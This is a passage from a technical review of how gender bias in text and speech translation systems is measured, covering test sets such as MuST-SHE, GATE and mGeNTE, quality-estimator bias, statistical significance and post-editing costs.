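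The first test used English sentences that do not reveal a person's gender, each paired with feminine and masculine translations that were otherwise the same. Both translations are correct, so an unbiased quality estimator should score them equally. Nearly all the estimators scored the masculine versions higher in nearly every language, and most also scored gender-neutral versions lower than gendered ones.

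The second test used sentences with a gender cue, so only one translation is correct. An estimator makes an error if it fails to give that translation the higher score. Zaranis and colleagues divided the error rate for women by the rate for men, so a ratio of 2 means the error rate was twice as high for women. The table gives averages over eight languages for four of the neural models. In the last two columns, the cue was in an earlier sentence, and the estimator received that sentence and its machine translation.

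| Estimator | Errors, cue in same sentence (%) | Ratio, women to men | Errors, cue in earlier sentence (%) | Ratio, women to men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 11 | 1.70 | 19 | 6.68 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 7 | 0.87 | 14 | 4.85 |
| xCOMET XL | 10 | 1.81 | 24 | 7.03 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 12 | 1.19 | 28 | 1.60 |

Without a translation of the earlier sentence, CometKiwi 22 made more errors (28 per cent), but its ratio was 0.84. Adding the translation reduced its errors mainly for men, which lowered the total but greatly widened the disparity. An evaluator who chose the set-up with fewer total errors would have picked the more biased one.

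An estimator can also seem fair because it does not detect gender. The language model Mistral 7B gave feminine and masculine translations almost equal scores when the gender was unknown. But when the same sentence contained a gender cue, it failed to give the correct translation a higher score 74 per cent of the time, and it often gave both versions the same score. Zaranis and colleagues therefore judge estimators on both tests.

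They repeated the second test with output from Google Translate because human translations might be unusual. They kept only pairs in which both genders were correct and the BLEU scores were similar, which left about half the data. All seven neural estimators still made more errors for women than for men, with ratios from 1.17 to 1.96.

Even a small preference can have practical effects, because developers often use estimators to remove poor translations from training data. In an Italian example, a cutoff of 0.8 would keep 75 per cent of the masculine translations and 63 per cent of the feminine ones, although each pair differed only in gender. If the data were evenly split before filtering, about 46 per cent of what remained would be feminine.

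The effect was smaller when estimators chose the best of 50 candidate translations from a Tower model. Compared with the model's ordinary output, the translations were slightly more masculine with CometKiwi 22 and slightly less masculine with CometKiwi 23 XXL. Both estimators improved COMET scores by about the same amount for women and men.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, try to correct this bias without replacing the estimator. A language model looks for gender cues and rewrites the translation with other genders. The estimator scores all the versions, and the language model gives its own score after comparing them. If the original sentence does not reveal gender, the bias *b* is the highest of the estimator's scores minus the lowest. If it does reveal gender, *b* is the amount by which the estimator prefers a version with the wrong gender. The final score is

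*w* × *q*<sub>language model</sub> + (1 − *w*) × *q*<sub>estimator</sub>, where *w* = 5*b* / (1 + 5*b*)

For example, if an estimator gives the masculine version 0.85 and the feminine one 0.81, *b* is 0.04 and *w* is one sixth. The estimator's original score then makes up five sixths of the result. If the estimator scores both versions equally, its score does not change.

When gender was unknown, CometKiwi 22 scored feminine translations at an average of 98.5 per cent of the masculine score across six languages. FairQE raised this to 99.4 per cent. More than half of the improvement remained when Jang and colleagues left out the rewritten versions, so much of it came from having a language model consider gender cues. In sentences with a cue, the share of correct preferences rose from 55.3 to 74.0 per cent in Hindi, and by smaller amounts in Arabic and German, where it was already at least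 95 per cent.

FairQE's agreement with human quality ratings also improved, from 0.743 to 0.812 on a combined measure for English to German. This improvement probably comes more from the added language model than from the handling of gender, because the same language model scored 0.830 when it only listed translation errors. However, it was more biased than CometKiwi 22 when used that way, scoring feminine translations at 97.1 per cent of the masculine score. The accuracies for sentences with a cue combine women and men, so a separate error rate for each gender would be needed to show whether FairQE narrowed the disparity that Zaranis and colleagues found.

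## Sentences that do not reveal gender

A system that receives only the text "I am a teacher" has no way to choose between French *je suis enseignante* and *je suis enseignant*, so the test forces it to predict the speaker's gender, just as the Hungarian templates did. Yet the sentence seems ideal under the 2020 specification, because people say it in ordinary life and a compiler can collect equal numbers of such sentences from women and men. Ambiguous cases of this kind make up 55 per cent of the items in MuST-SHE's first release.

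Bentivogli and colleagues included these sentences because they built the set for speech translation, where the recording can provide evidence of gender that the text lacks. A system has to guess the gender only if it works from text, as in the tests Gaido and colleagues ran on the same sentences.

### Two ways to read a wrong answer

Suppose a woman says "I was born in Mumbai" and a text-only system translates it into Italian as *sono nato*, which describes her as a man. Researchers can treat this as an error against the speaker, because she has to correct it whatever information the system had. They can then count it as a burden on users and compare systems that receive different information, such as a recording or a gender label. They cannot conclude that the system misread the sentence, because a human translator with only the transcript could make the same mistake.

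The other way is to treat the answer as one observation of the system's default. No single choice is then wrong, as Rescigno and colleagues argue, but a large majority of masculine forms is evidence that the system is biased. This doesn't require knowing the speakers' gender.

Overall accuracy is useless for measuring the default. Let *A*<sub>f</sub> and *A*<sub>m</sub> be the gender accuracy for women and men, as proportions. If a system has no evidence and writes masculine forms at a rate *m*, then *A*<sub>m</sub> = *m* and *A*<sub>f</sub> = 1 − *m*. Their average is always one half. The separate accuracies are more informative. If the numbers of scored feminine and masculine words are equal,

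masculine share = (*A*<sub>m</sub> + 1 − *A*<sub>f</sub>) / 2

use of evidence = *A*<sub>m</sub> + *A*<sub>f</sub> − 1

The second quantity, use of evidence, is 0 for a system that has no evidence of the speaker's gender and 1 for a system that is always right. Gaido and colleagues' text model in Italian has accuracies of 16.2 per cent (feminine) and 88.5 per cent (masculine), which give a masculine share of 86 per cent. Its use of evidence is about 5 points, within the margin of error of about 6 points.

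Neither reading gives a system credit for avoiding the choice of gender. A translator who doesn't know the speaker's gender could write *j'enseigne* (I teach), which is correct for anyone, but MuST-SHE's scoring treats this as a missing word.

### The voice as a cue

A speech translation system could infer a speaker's gender from their voice, most obviously from its pitch. The guess is often right, but it can misgender people. Women and children are hard to tell apart by pitch, and the voice of a transgender speaker or someone with a vocal impairment may not match the gendered forms they want.

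Gaido and colleagues labeled the speakers' gender using the pronouns in their TED profiles. These pronouns show which gendered forms a translation has to reproduce. Software that labels gender by pitch would have made more errors for some groups than others, and those errors would have become part of data meant for studying bias.

The labels are therefore sound, but a system can still score well by relying entirely on the voice, because the TED data contain almost no speakers whose voices conflict with their pronouns. Gaido and colleagues had to simulate such speakers by giving their systems the opposite gender label. A high score on the ambiguous cases shows that a system serves most speakers in the TED data well, but not that it would be safe for everyone.

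Many newer systems make little use of the voice. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2025) compared three models on MuST-SHE's ambiguous cases. One was an encoder-decoder model trained only on speech and its translations. The others, ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T, connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through adapters, which convert the speech into a form the text model can use. The table gives averages over Spanish, French and Italian, with the last two columns calculated from the formulas above. COMET measures overall quality.

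| Model | COMET | Feminine accuracy (%) | Masculine accuracy (%) | Masculine share (%) | Use of evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 74.8 | 78.5 | 92.3 | 57 | 71 |
| ZeroSwot | 83.9 | 50.7 | 74.9 | 62 | 26 |
| SeamlessM4T | 80.4 | 14.3 | 90.3 | 88 | 5 |

SeamlessM4T receives the recording but matches the speaker's gender about as poorly as a system given only the transcript. The encoder-decoder model has the lowest translation quality of the three but is by far the best at matching the speaker's gender.

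To find out why, Fucci and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the speaker's gender from a model's internal representations. The average F1 score was 94.6 for the encoder-decoder model. For ZeroSwot, it fell from 89.6 before the adapter to 61.4 after it, and for SeamlessM4T, from 68.5 to 54.0. The adapters seem to remove much of the information about gender. Across the models and languages, the probe's score predicted gender accuracy almost perfectly, although three models are too few to establish a general rule.

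Researchers often remove information about gender to make systems fairer, but here the model that kept it worked better for women. Fucci and colleagues still caution against routinely using a person's voice to choose a gender, since this bases decisions on physical traits.

### How a model gets from the voice to a word

*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at how models make this choice, using the same encoder-decoder model, a Transformer, and a set of models with a different type of encoder, called a Conformer. All were trained only on MuST-C, so the researchers could count how often each word form appeared in the training data. They tested the models on 309 to 453 gender-marked words about the speaker per language, from MuST-SHE. The Transformer was right for 77 to 81 per cent of feminine words, compared with 39 to 50 per cent for the Conformers.

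The researchers first checked whether the models chose whichever form was more common in training. On average, the masculine form accounted for about 70 per cent of a word's occurrences. Yet when the Transformer wrote a feminine form, it was usually the rarer one, as with 140 of the 152 feminine words in Italian. The model was therefore not just choosing the more common form of each word. However, a model that followed the speaker's voice perfectly would show the same pattern, so the count is of little use in explaining where the errors come from.

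Next, they replaced the encoder's output with zeros. This removes the recording and leaves only what the decoder, the part that writes the translation, has learned to expect. The Transformer then gave the masculine form an average of 74 to 81 per cent of the probability shared between the two forms, more than its share of the training data. For the Conformers, the average was only 63 to 64 per cent.

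The Conformers therefore had the weaker masculine default but made many more errors on women. A test of the default alone would have wrongly ranked them as better for women than the Transformer. The Conformers' final choices followed the default more closely, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the Transformer. In one example, a woman says she has "become" a student. The Transformer's decoder alone gave the masculine *diventato* a probability of 0.85 relative to the feminine *diventata*. When the model also used the recording, it gave *diventata* a probability of 0.99.

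Finally, Conti and colleagues hid parts of the recording's spectrogram, a picture of its frequencies over time, to find which parts affected the model's choice of gender. To check the result, they hid the most important parts, up to 20 per cent of the total, and the model switched gender in 37 to 47 per cent of examples.

In those examples, the highest-scoring cues were the formants, the resonant frequencies that distinguish vowels and also tend to differ between women and men. Pitch may also have contributed, because the hidden parts nearly always included some of the pitch range. But a tool that disguises only a voice's pitch would probably not stop a model from inferring gender.

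The word "I" was also unexpectedly important. It was the highest-scoring word in 36 to 46 per cent of the examples where the Transformer switched gender. Counting "me", "my" and similar words raised this to between 43 and 54 per cent, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for the Conformers. The Transformer seems to use the sound of "I" much as a text model uses "she", to link a gender-marked word to a person whose gender it can detect.

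Hiding parts of the recording changed 52 to 67 per cent of the Transformer's feminine words but only 19 to 25 per cent of its masculine ones. This is consistent with a masculine default, in which the model writes masculine forms unless there is evidence for feminine ones. The findings about formants and "I" apply only to the examples that switched, which were fewer than half. They also come from small models that translate less well than current systems, and Conti and colleagues did not test language models that accept speech.

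### GATE and multiple translations

A test can accept more than one answer. *GATE* (Rarrick, Naik and colleagues, 2023) provides a translation for every possible combination of genders, so a sentence with one person of unknown gender has two translations, and a sentence with two such people has four. The translations differ only in the words that must change with gender.

| Target language | One person | Two or more people | Total |
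|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 1,501 | 323 | 1,824 |
| French | 1,550 | 444 | 1,994 |
| Italian | 1,507 | 762 | 2,269 |

The number of translations depends on the number of people, not the number of nouns. "I'd rather be a nurse than a lawyer" has two Spanish versions because both nouns describe the speaker, one with *enfermera* and *abogada* and the other with *enfermero* and *abogado*. When Rarrick and colleagues tried this sentence in March 2023, Google Translate offered two translations but kept the nurse feminine in both.

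GATE only partly meets the requirement for natural data. The linguists who compiled it could take sentences from real text, adapt them or write their own, as long as the sentences sounded natural in both languages. The linguists aimed for difficulty and variety, so the set does not represent ordinary usage.

Rarrick and colleagues at Microsoft designed the set for rewriters, programs that turn a feminine translation into a masculine one or the reverse. A rewrite counts as correct only if the whole sentence matches the reference, because a partial change usually breaks the grammar or alters the meaning. Precision is the share of attempted rewrites that are correct, and recall is the share of all sentences that the program rewrites correctly.

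Rarrick and colleagues' own rewriter had a precision of at least 0.91 in every language, but its recall was only 0.27 to 0.50, partly because it skipped sentences of more than 20 words. Recall was lower for feminine versions than for masculine ones, most noticeably in Italian (0.32 compared with 0.47). The rewriter used a translation model to choose between possible versions, and they suggest that this model's bias toward masculine forms explains the difference.

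Every GATE sentence includes at least one person of unknown gender, so a program that always offered two translations would not lose points for doing so. Rarrick and colleagues recommend adding sentences that do reveal gender, including those from Vanmassenhove and Monti's set.

### GeNTE and neutral translations

Another solution is to ask for a translation that doesn't mark gender. FBK's GeNTE has 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament with Italian translations. Half do not reveal the gender of the people they mention and call for a neutral translation. The other half contain a cue such as "he" or "Mrs" and call for a gendered one, so a system that neutralised everything would be right only half the time. *GFG* (2024), a set of tasks on gender-fair Italian that includes GeNTE, explains that both halves are there because neutral language is right when gender is unknown or irrelevant,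 but an overcorrection when gender is known and relevant.

Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Inclusivity Gap*, extended the set to Spanish, German and Greek as mGeNTE, with 1,500 sentences for each language. Here are two of the English sentences with their Italian translations:

| English | Gendered Italian | Neutral Italian | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensioners are in favour | *I pensionati sono favorevoli* | *Le persone pensionate sono favorevoli* | Neutral |
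| the Commissioner will promise that he will | *il Commissario* | *il membro della Commissione* | Gendered |

The gendered half is also balanced between women and men, but the original speeches had too few feminine cases. mGeNTE made between 621 and 702 edits in each of the three new languages, about 60 per cent of them to change masculine sentences into feminine ones. It also simplified some sentences that mentioned several people. Like MT-GenEval, it gave up some naturalness for balance.

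Neutral translation is easier in GeNTE's parliamentary text than in a TED talk, because parliamentary language is formal and institutions often encourage neutral wording. *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024) reports that GeNTE's compilers also made sure a neutral translation was possible for every person of unknown gender. Success on GeNTE would therefore not show that a system could find a natural neutral version of *sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai*.

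Neutral translations are also harder to score. When three professional translators neutralised the same sentence, they all chose the same wording only 9 to 15 per cent of the time, depending on the language. Matching words against a reference would therefore reject many good answers. Savoldi and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify each translation as gendered or neutral. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 92 per cent of 1,000 translations.

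They tested five open models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model first had to label the English sentence as gendered or neutral, then translate it to match the label. The models labelled sentences well, with average F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.94, and translated the gendered ones correctly very consistently. But even after labelling a sentence as neutral, they often failed to translate it neutrally, especially into Italian and Greek. In many cases, the translation matched a neutral label less than half the time.

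The labelling results may overstate the models' ability. An analysis of Qwen, the best of the five, suggested that it labelled sentences neutral when they lacked words such as "he" and "she", a shortcut that works almost perfectly in this set. The neutral label also had about the same influence on Qwen's output whether the translation was neutral or gendered, so choosing the right label did little to help the model write the translation.

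More detailed instructions and guidelines improved the neutral translations, and larger models benefited most. Without either, Llama 3.3 70B did no better than the small models. A model's mGeNTE score therefore depends partly on the prompt. All five models date from 2024, and stronger models may have closed much of the gap.

### Prior Bias

GATE and mGeNTE test whether a system can do something better than guess. Manna and colleagues instead measured the guess itself, using the version of WinoMT in which "they" replaces "he" and "she". In one sentence, a developer visits the hairdresser "because they needed to cut their hair". WinoMT's software determines the gender of the developer in the Italian translation. If *M* is the number of masculine results and *F* the number of feminine ones, then

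Prior Bias = *M* / (*M* + *F*)

A value of 50 per cent means that the model has no overall preference for either gender. The sentences contain no gender cue, so no answer counts as wrong. The measure is therefore based on the second reading of ambiguous cases, in which the model's answers are evidence of a default.

Manna and colleagues tested three models, all with the decoder-only design used by most current language models. Llama 2 is a general model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on text in several languages and on translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of tasks and good responses. The last three columns below come from the original sentences, and the last one counts pairs in which both the "he" and "she" versions are right.

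| Model | Prior Bias, masculine (%) | Feminine accuracy (%) | Masculine accuracy (%) | Pairs right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.3 | 23.3 | 80.8 | 13.1 |
| TowerBase | 85.6 | 22.6 | 78.4 | 12.3 |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2 | 52.0 | 72.9 | 36.7 |

Combining the measures distinguishes a strong default from a failure to use the pronoun as a cue. Llama 2 wrote feminine forms 15 per cent of the time with "they" and only slightly more often with "she", so the pronoun had little effect. TowerInstruct wrote them 25 per cent of the time with "they" and at least 52 per cent with "she". Instruction tuning weakened the default and made the model more responsive to the pronoun, but less accurate for men.

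Further training on translation changed the model internally without improving its output. In one part of the network, the attention given to "she" when translating the noun rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase, and then only to 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Manna and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to detect the pronoun before instruction tuning taught it to use it. This is plausible, but attention is only indirect evidence of what causes an output. The experiment also covers only one family of models, and nobody has established which part of the tuning changed the output.

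The measure leaves out translations for which the software finds no gender. Some of these are errors, but others may be successful neutral translations. A model that wrote 85 neutral translations, 12 masculine and 3 feminine would have a Prior Bias of 80 per cent, the same as one that wrote 80 masculine and 20 feminine. Publishing the share of translations with no detected gender would distinguish the two models.

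Prior Bias is also measured on WinoMT's narrow range of sentences, but the default appears in other sentences too. Applying the same formula to Rescigno and colleagues' counts from MuST-SHE gives 86 per cent for TowerLLM, and those sentences come from real talks and include many words other than occupations.

### What a two-way balance leaves out

Test sets split equally between feminine and masculine cases exclude people who are neither women nor men, or who don't want either form used for them. The test makers acknowledge this and give several reasons for it.

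Bentivogli and colleagues wrote that gender is not necessarily binary, but that speech translation had little data and they had to rely on the distinction found in existing language. Gaido and colleagues found TED speakers who use "they", but left them out of the training data because there were very few and because the human translators had not referred to them with neutral forms, which are hard to sustain in a language with grammatical gender. Manna and colleagues explain that WinoMT's labels and the software that checks the translations both assume two genders. Conti and colleagues write that their method needs a pair of opposite forms to compare, and that no speech test set provides similar annotations for non-binary alternatives.

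These are good reasons for the limits of particular experiments, but they also show a problem with requiring natural data. A set built from existing translations can contain only the forms that translators have used. If they gave a non-binary speaker masculine forms, copying the mistake or dropping the speaker would make the test unfair, so someone has to write a new reference, as professional translators did for GeNTE.

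Neutral references do not suit everyone either. Savoldi and colleagues distinguish neutral language, which avoids mentioning gender, from new pronouns and word endings that make non-binary people visible. They instructed the models to avoid new endings, so mGeNTE does not test them. Neo-GATE covers them with 841 English–Italian examples that people wrote for the purpose.

Adding a third group of equal size to MuST-SHE, for non-binary speakers, would be difficult because so few natural examples exist. It would also need different scoring, since a speaker might want neutral wording, a new ending or one of the existing forms. A separate set could record each speaker's preference and accept several translations that respect it.

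## What a score can and cannot show

Two public competitions for translation systems have used the German extension of MuST-SHE, which has 46 ambiguous and 154 unambiguous sentences, split equally between feminine and masculine cases. In 2023, Savoldi and colleagues scored 11 systems that translated the written sentences, including commercial services under code names and GPT-4 with five examples in its prompt. In 2024, Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues added the recordings and scored 13 speech translation systems from four teams (*FBK@IWSLT Test Suites Task*). The table gives each year's range of gender accuracy, with the average in brackets.

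| Cases | Annotated words | 2023, text systems (%) | 2024, speech systems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, feminine | 35 | 10.5 to 50.0 (23.0) | 39.1 to 68.2 (49.2) |
| Ambiguous, masculine | 38 | 84.0 to 100 (92.9) | 65.4 to 87.0 (79.3) |
| Unambiguous, feminine | 121 | 81.3 to 87.4 (85.0) | 85.1 to 87.6 (86.0) |
| Unambiguous, masculine | 155 | 74.6 to 81.3 (79.0) | 79.2 to 83.3 (81.2) |
| All | 349 | 74.0 to 80.1 (78.1) | 77.4 to 83.0 (80.2) |

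The systems did slightly better on feminine forms when the sentence contained a gender cue, but strongly favoured masculine forms when it didn't. The gap on these ambiguous cases averaged 70 points in 2023 and 30 in 2024, on the same sentences but with different systems.

### How one figure hid the gap

The overall scores barely reflect how well a system handles ambiguous feminine words. GPT-4 got 10.5 per cent of these words right and the system Online-M got 50 per cent, yet their overall scores were 77.9 and 80.1 per cent.

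A masculine default may have little effect on overall accuracy, mostly because only a tenth of the annotated words are feminine and ambiguous. If a system's accuracy on those words fell from 50 to 10 per cent and nothing else changed, its overall accuracy would drop by about four points. A system that defaults to the masculine also gets nearly all the ambiguous masculine words right, which makes up for much of the loss.

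Readers need scores separated by both gender and ambiguity, because separating them by gender alone can hide large gaps. In 2024, the NYA team's main system scored 77.5 per cent on feminine words and 81.7 per cent on masculine ones. But it scored 48 points higher on masculine words than on feminine ones when the words were ambiguous, and 5 points higher on feminine words when they were unambiguous.

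Sometimes even four figures are too few to show a system's bias. *GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025) tested whether systems treat a writer who uses "I" as masculine or feminine in texts about products. No system favoured the feminine overall, and in each language pair seven systems had a gender score between −10 and 10, which counts as balanced. These seven were still biased, but their biases differed between product categories and largely cancelled out in the total.

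### Which differences are larger than chance

GPT-4's score of 10.53 per cent must come from 2 correct out of 19 that could be scored, because the group has only 35 words. The usual margin of error, 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is 14 points, which would put the lower limit below zero. The Wilson interval, which is better suited to small samples, runs from 3 to 31 per cent.

The same method works for differences between scores. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages, and the intervals assume that each word is an independent test.

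| Comparison | Scores | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ambiguous: masculine against feminine | 23 of 24, 2 of 19 | 85 | 59 to 94 |
| Online-M, ambiguous: masculine against feminine | 21 of 25, 13 of 26 | 34 | 8 to 54 |
| Ambiguous feminine: Online-M against GPT-4 | 13 of 26, 2 of 19 | 39 | 12 to 59 |
| Ambiguous feminine: Online-M against the second-best system | 13 of 26, 9 of 25 | 14 | −12 to 38 |
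| Overall, 2023: best system against worst | 80.1%, 74.0% | 6 | −1 to 13 |
| Best system of 2024, ambiguous: masculine against feminine | 24 of 28, 15 of 22 | 18 | −6 to 40 |

The masculine default in 2023 is beyond reasonable doubt, since even the least biased system has an interval above zero. The evidence for the ranking of the systems is much weaker. Online-M came first, but its lead over the runner-up on ambiguous feminine words could easily be due to chance, and so could the six-point gap between first and last place overall.

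Online-M's lead over GPT-4 looks solid on its own, but the 11 systems form 55 pairs, and if all the systems were equally good, about three pairs would still differ by chance at the 95 per cent level. The true intervals are also somewhat wider because the words are not fully independent, since an article nearly always matches its noun. All the systems translated the same sentences, so comparing them sentence by sentence could detect smaller differences, but this would require the translations as well as the published percentages.

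All 24 systems did better on unambiguous feminine words than on masculine ones. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from 24 separate test sets, because every system translated the same 154 sentences, and the feminine ones may simply be easier. For any one system, the difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, and most of the differences are smaller than that.

Other results are statistically clear but hard to interpret. Every speech system in the 2024 competition was a cascade, so the translation step had no access to the speaker's voice and should have been reduced to guessing in ambiguous cases. Yet the best system got 68 per cent of the feminine words and 86 per cent of the masculine ones right, a score of 54 points for use of evidence, with a margin of about 23. Hints in the subject of the talk or memorised TED translations could explain this, and the score cannot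 distinguish between them.

### How many cases a claim needs

Savoldi and colleagues warn that their set has too few gender-marked words to show that a system is free of bias, even if the system performs equally well for both genders. For example, the best system of 2024 has an 18-point gap that is not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a gap of 40 points.

Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, worked out how large a test set must be to support a claim of bias. If δ is the observed difference between two groups, the number of examples *n* must satisfy

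*n* > (2σ² + 2*C*δ/(3γ)) × ln(2/(1 − ρ)) / δ²

where ρ is the level of confidence, *C* the cost of one error, γ the smaller group's share of the data and σ² the variance. For a 5-point difference, 95 per cent confidence, two equal groups and the largest possible variance, the answer is 11,903. WinoBias, then the largest set of its kind, has 3,160 sentences and could establish only differences of 9.75 points or more.

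These requirements are stricter than necessary, because the formula comes from Bernstein's inequality, which holds for any distribution, and the largest possible variance would occur only if a system were always wrong. In Ethayarajh's trial on another dataset, the 95 per cent intervals contained the true difference every time, even with samples of 100. For accuracies near 50 per cent, an observed 5-point difference is significant under the ordinary calculation if there are about 1,540 examples. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a true 5-point difference requires about 3,140.

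Even the lower figure is more than the 1,095 items in the Italian part of MuST-SHE, and far more than the 200 in German. Natural sets of this size can reveal a strong masculine default but not a slight one. BUG is large enough to detect a slight one, but about 15 per cent of its labels are wrong.

*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes measuring bias by the sample size needed to detect it. The more examples a researcher needs to detect a difference, the less biased the system. Changing the required confidence or statistical power multiplies every result by the same constant, so it does not affect how systems compare. The measure could make it easier to judge how serious a small bias is, but researchers still have to estimate the error rates it depends on, and 19 words give a poor estimate.

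### Whether scores track the work that errors cause

Even a precise score would not measure how much a biased translation harms the person who uses it. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured this directly. They also found that only 24 of 105 papers on gender in machine translation involved people in measuring bias, mostly as judges of the output rather than as users.

The study's 88 participants corrected Google Translate output so that it referred to either a woman or a man. Most were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students. Each sample had 250 sentences, and different people edited the feminine and masculine versions of the same sentence, so nobody could benefit from having seen it before. The samples came from MuST-SHE's ambiguous cases and from two parts of MT-GenEval, one with gender cues and one without.

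The table gives feminine results first and masculine results second. HTER is the number of edits as a percentage of the length of the text.

| Sample | Editing time (hours:minutes) | HTER | Sentences edited, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, MT-GenEval with cues | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.2 / 5.2 | 142 / 83 |
| Italian, MuST-SHE | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.1 / 3.2 | 226 / 58 |
| Italian, MT-GenEval without cues | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.5 / 5.5 | 243 / 70 |
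| Spanish, MT-GenEval without cues | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.9 / 5.8 | 242 / 93 |
| German, MT-GenEval without cues | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.6 / 2.5 | 228 / 40 |
| Italian, same sentences, students | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.2 / 1.8 | 242 / 38 |
| Average | 2:27 / 1:08 | 12.7 / 4.0 | 221 / 64 |

The published table lists the German masculine HTER as 5.47, but this report uses 2.54 because the table's average and percentage difference both imply that value.

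On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long and needed three times as many edits. Every difference was statistically significant. The gap was smallest when the English revealed the person's gender, but the feminine versions still took 36 per cent longer. Students had the widest gap in edits, apparently because they corrected little besides gender, whereas professionals also improved other parts of the translation.

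The time figures probably exaggerate the difference somewhat. A sentence that needed no change counted as zero seconds, although the editor still had to read it, and far more of the masculine sentences needed no change. The edit counts do not have this problem.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what a translator would charge for one Italian sample. They used the averages of the three samples that professionals edited, which were 5,629 English words and an HTER of 10.9 for feminine versions and 4.6 for masculine ones. Under a scheme that pays more for heavier editing, the feminine version costs €202.63, 14 per cent more than the masculine version at €177.30. If the translator charges by the word, both cost €177.30, and the extra work on the feminine version is unpaid. The 14 per cent figure is less reliable than the measurements behind it because the scheme has only a few price bands.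 The rate rises when HTER passes 10, so a slightly lower feminine average would have eliminated the estimated difference.

Automatic scores were a poor guide to differences in effort. Across sentences, the difference in BLEU between the feminine and masculine versions had a correlation of −0.19 with the difference in edits and −0.18 with the difference in time per word. The negative sign is expected, since a better score should mean less work, but correlations this weak account for less than 4 per cent of the variation, and COMET did no better.

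This result is serious for anyone who reports bias as a gap in BLEU, but it has less bearing on gender accuracy, which the study did not compare with effort. BLEU is also unreliable for single sentences, and a score could predict the total work in a large sample without predicting the work each sentence needs. The experiment covers only one translation system. It also uses only sentences that mention people, so the average user of Google Translate would lose less time than these figures suggest.

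Newer automatic measures do not yet reliably detect gender errors in speech translation. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (Züfle, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether quality estimators scored a correct translation higher than one in the wrong gender, using 1,612 recordings from MuST-SHE. CometKiwi, which uses only text, did so in 55 to 62 per cent of pairs, depending on the language. BLASER, which uses the recording, did so in about 52 per cent. A speech language model used as a judge gave both translations the same score in most pairs, and instructing it to listen for gender cues did not consistently improve its results.

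A small classifier could recover the speaker's gender from the language model's internal representations with high accuracy, but the model did not use this information when scoring. Evaluators who want to know whether a translation matches the speaker's gender still need annotated words or human judges.

### Recent scores and how much room is left

Large speech systems have scored among the worst on MuST-SHE's ambiguous cases. *Addressing Speaker Gender Bias in Large Scale Speech Translation Systems* (Bansal, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's SeamlessM4T, Nvidia's Canary and a Microsoft system trained on 75,000 hours of speech. Microsoft produced its system's training translations with its own text translation service, so they carried over that service's masculine default.

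The researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the translations of two million training examples so that gendered forms matched the speaker's gender, then trained the system further. One version infers the speaker's gender from the voice, and another lets users choose feminine forms, masculine forms or an automatic mode.

| System | Spanish, feminine / masculine (%) | Italian, feminine / masculine (%) |
|---|---|---|
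| SeamlessM4T | 2.5 / 97.8 | 14.7 / 94.4 |
| Canary | 10.8 / 98.2 | not tested |
| Microsoft, before | 10.1 / 98.6 | 8.8 / 96.6 |
| Microsoft, after | 87.1 / 96.9 | 84.7 / 96.1 |
| Microsoft, automatic mode | 81.1 / 91.1 | 80.6 / 90.4 |

The improvement of more than 75 points is far too large to be chance, and accuracy for men hardly changed. It also shows that the technology could do better than the earlier low scores. Even the small Transformer that Conti and colleagues trained only on TED talks was far more accurate on feminine words than these large systems were without the extra training. The Microsoft system used the gender that users chose for 87.5 to 90.2 per cent of words, whatever the speaker's voice, so it could also serve people whose voice is a misleading cue to their gender.

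On unambiguous cases, the further training raised accuracy only from 80.5 to 82.1 per cent in Spanish and from 77.1 to 80.2 per cent in Italian.

General test sets give a more favourable picture because they measure overall translation quality, not whether a translation keeps the gender of the people mentioned. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) compared 22 systems on FLEURS, a general speech test set, and found that for most of them quality differed by no more than 2.4 points between female and male speakers. The same systems had much larger gender gaps on WinoST, the spoken version of WinoMT. A system can translate women's speech as well as men's and still use a masculine form for a female doctor. In systems that transcribe speech before translating it, the WinoST gap depended on the language model used for translation, and was large with Gemma 3 but much smaller with Tower+.

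Murillo and colleagues report ten effects each for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on their natural Basque set, and mark none of them as significant. These effects concern the quality of the whole translation, and both models still favoured the masculine when translating occupations out of Basque.

MT-GenEval seems to leave more room for improvement. When Merx and colleagues gave Gemma-3-27B the earlier sentence containing the cue, its strict accuracy ranged from 56.8 per cent in Hindi to 76.6 per cent in Spanish. Even when they gave it the person's gender, its accuracy did not exceed 81.9 per cent in any language.

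At face value, scores on both MuST-SHE and MT-GenEval have plenty of room to improve, except for masculine forms in ambiguous cases. But the highest achievable score is probably below 100 per cent, because the scoring software makes mistakes. Merx and colleagues found that MT-GenEval's rule marks the French *le 17 mars* (17 March) as wrongly masculine if the reference has *du 17 mars*, because *le* happens to appear only in the opposite-gender reference.

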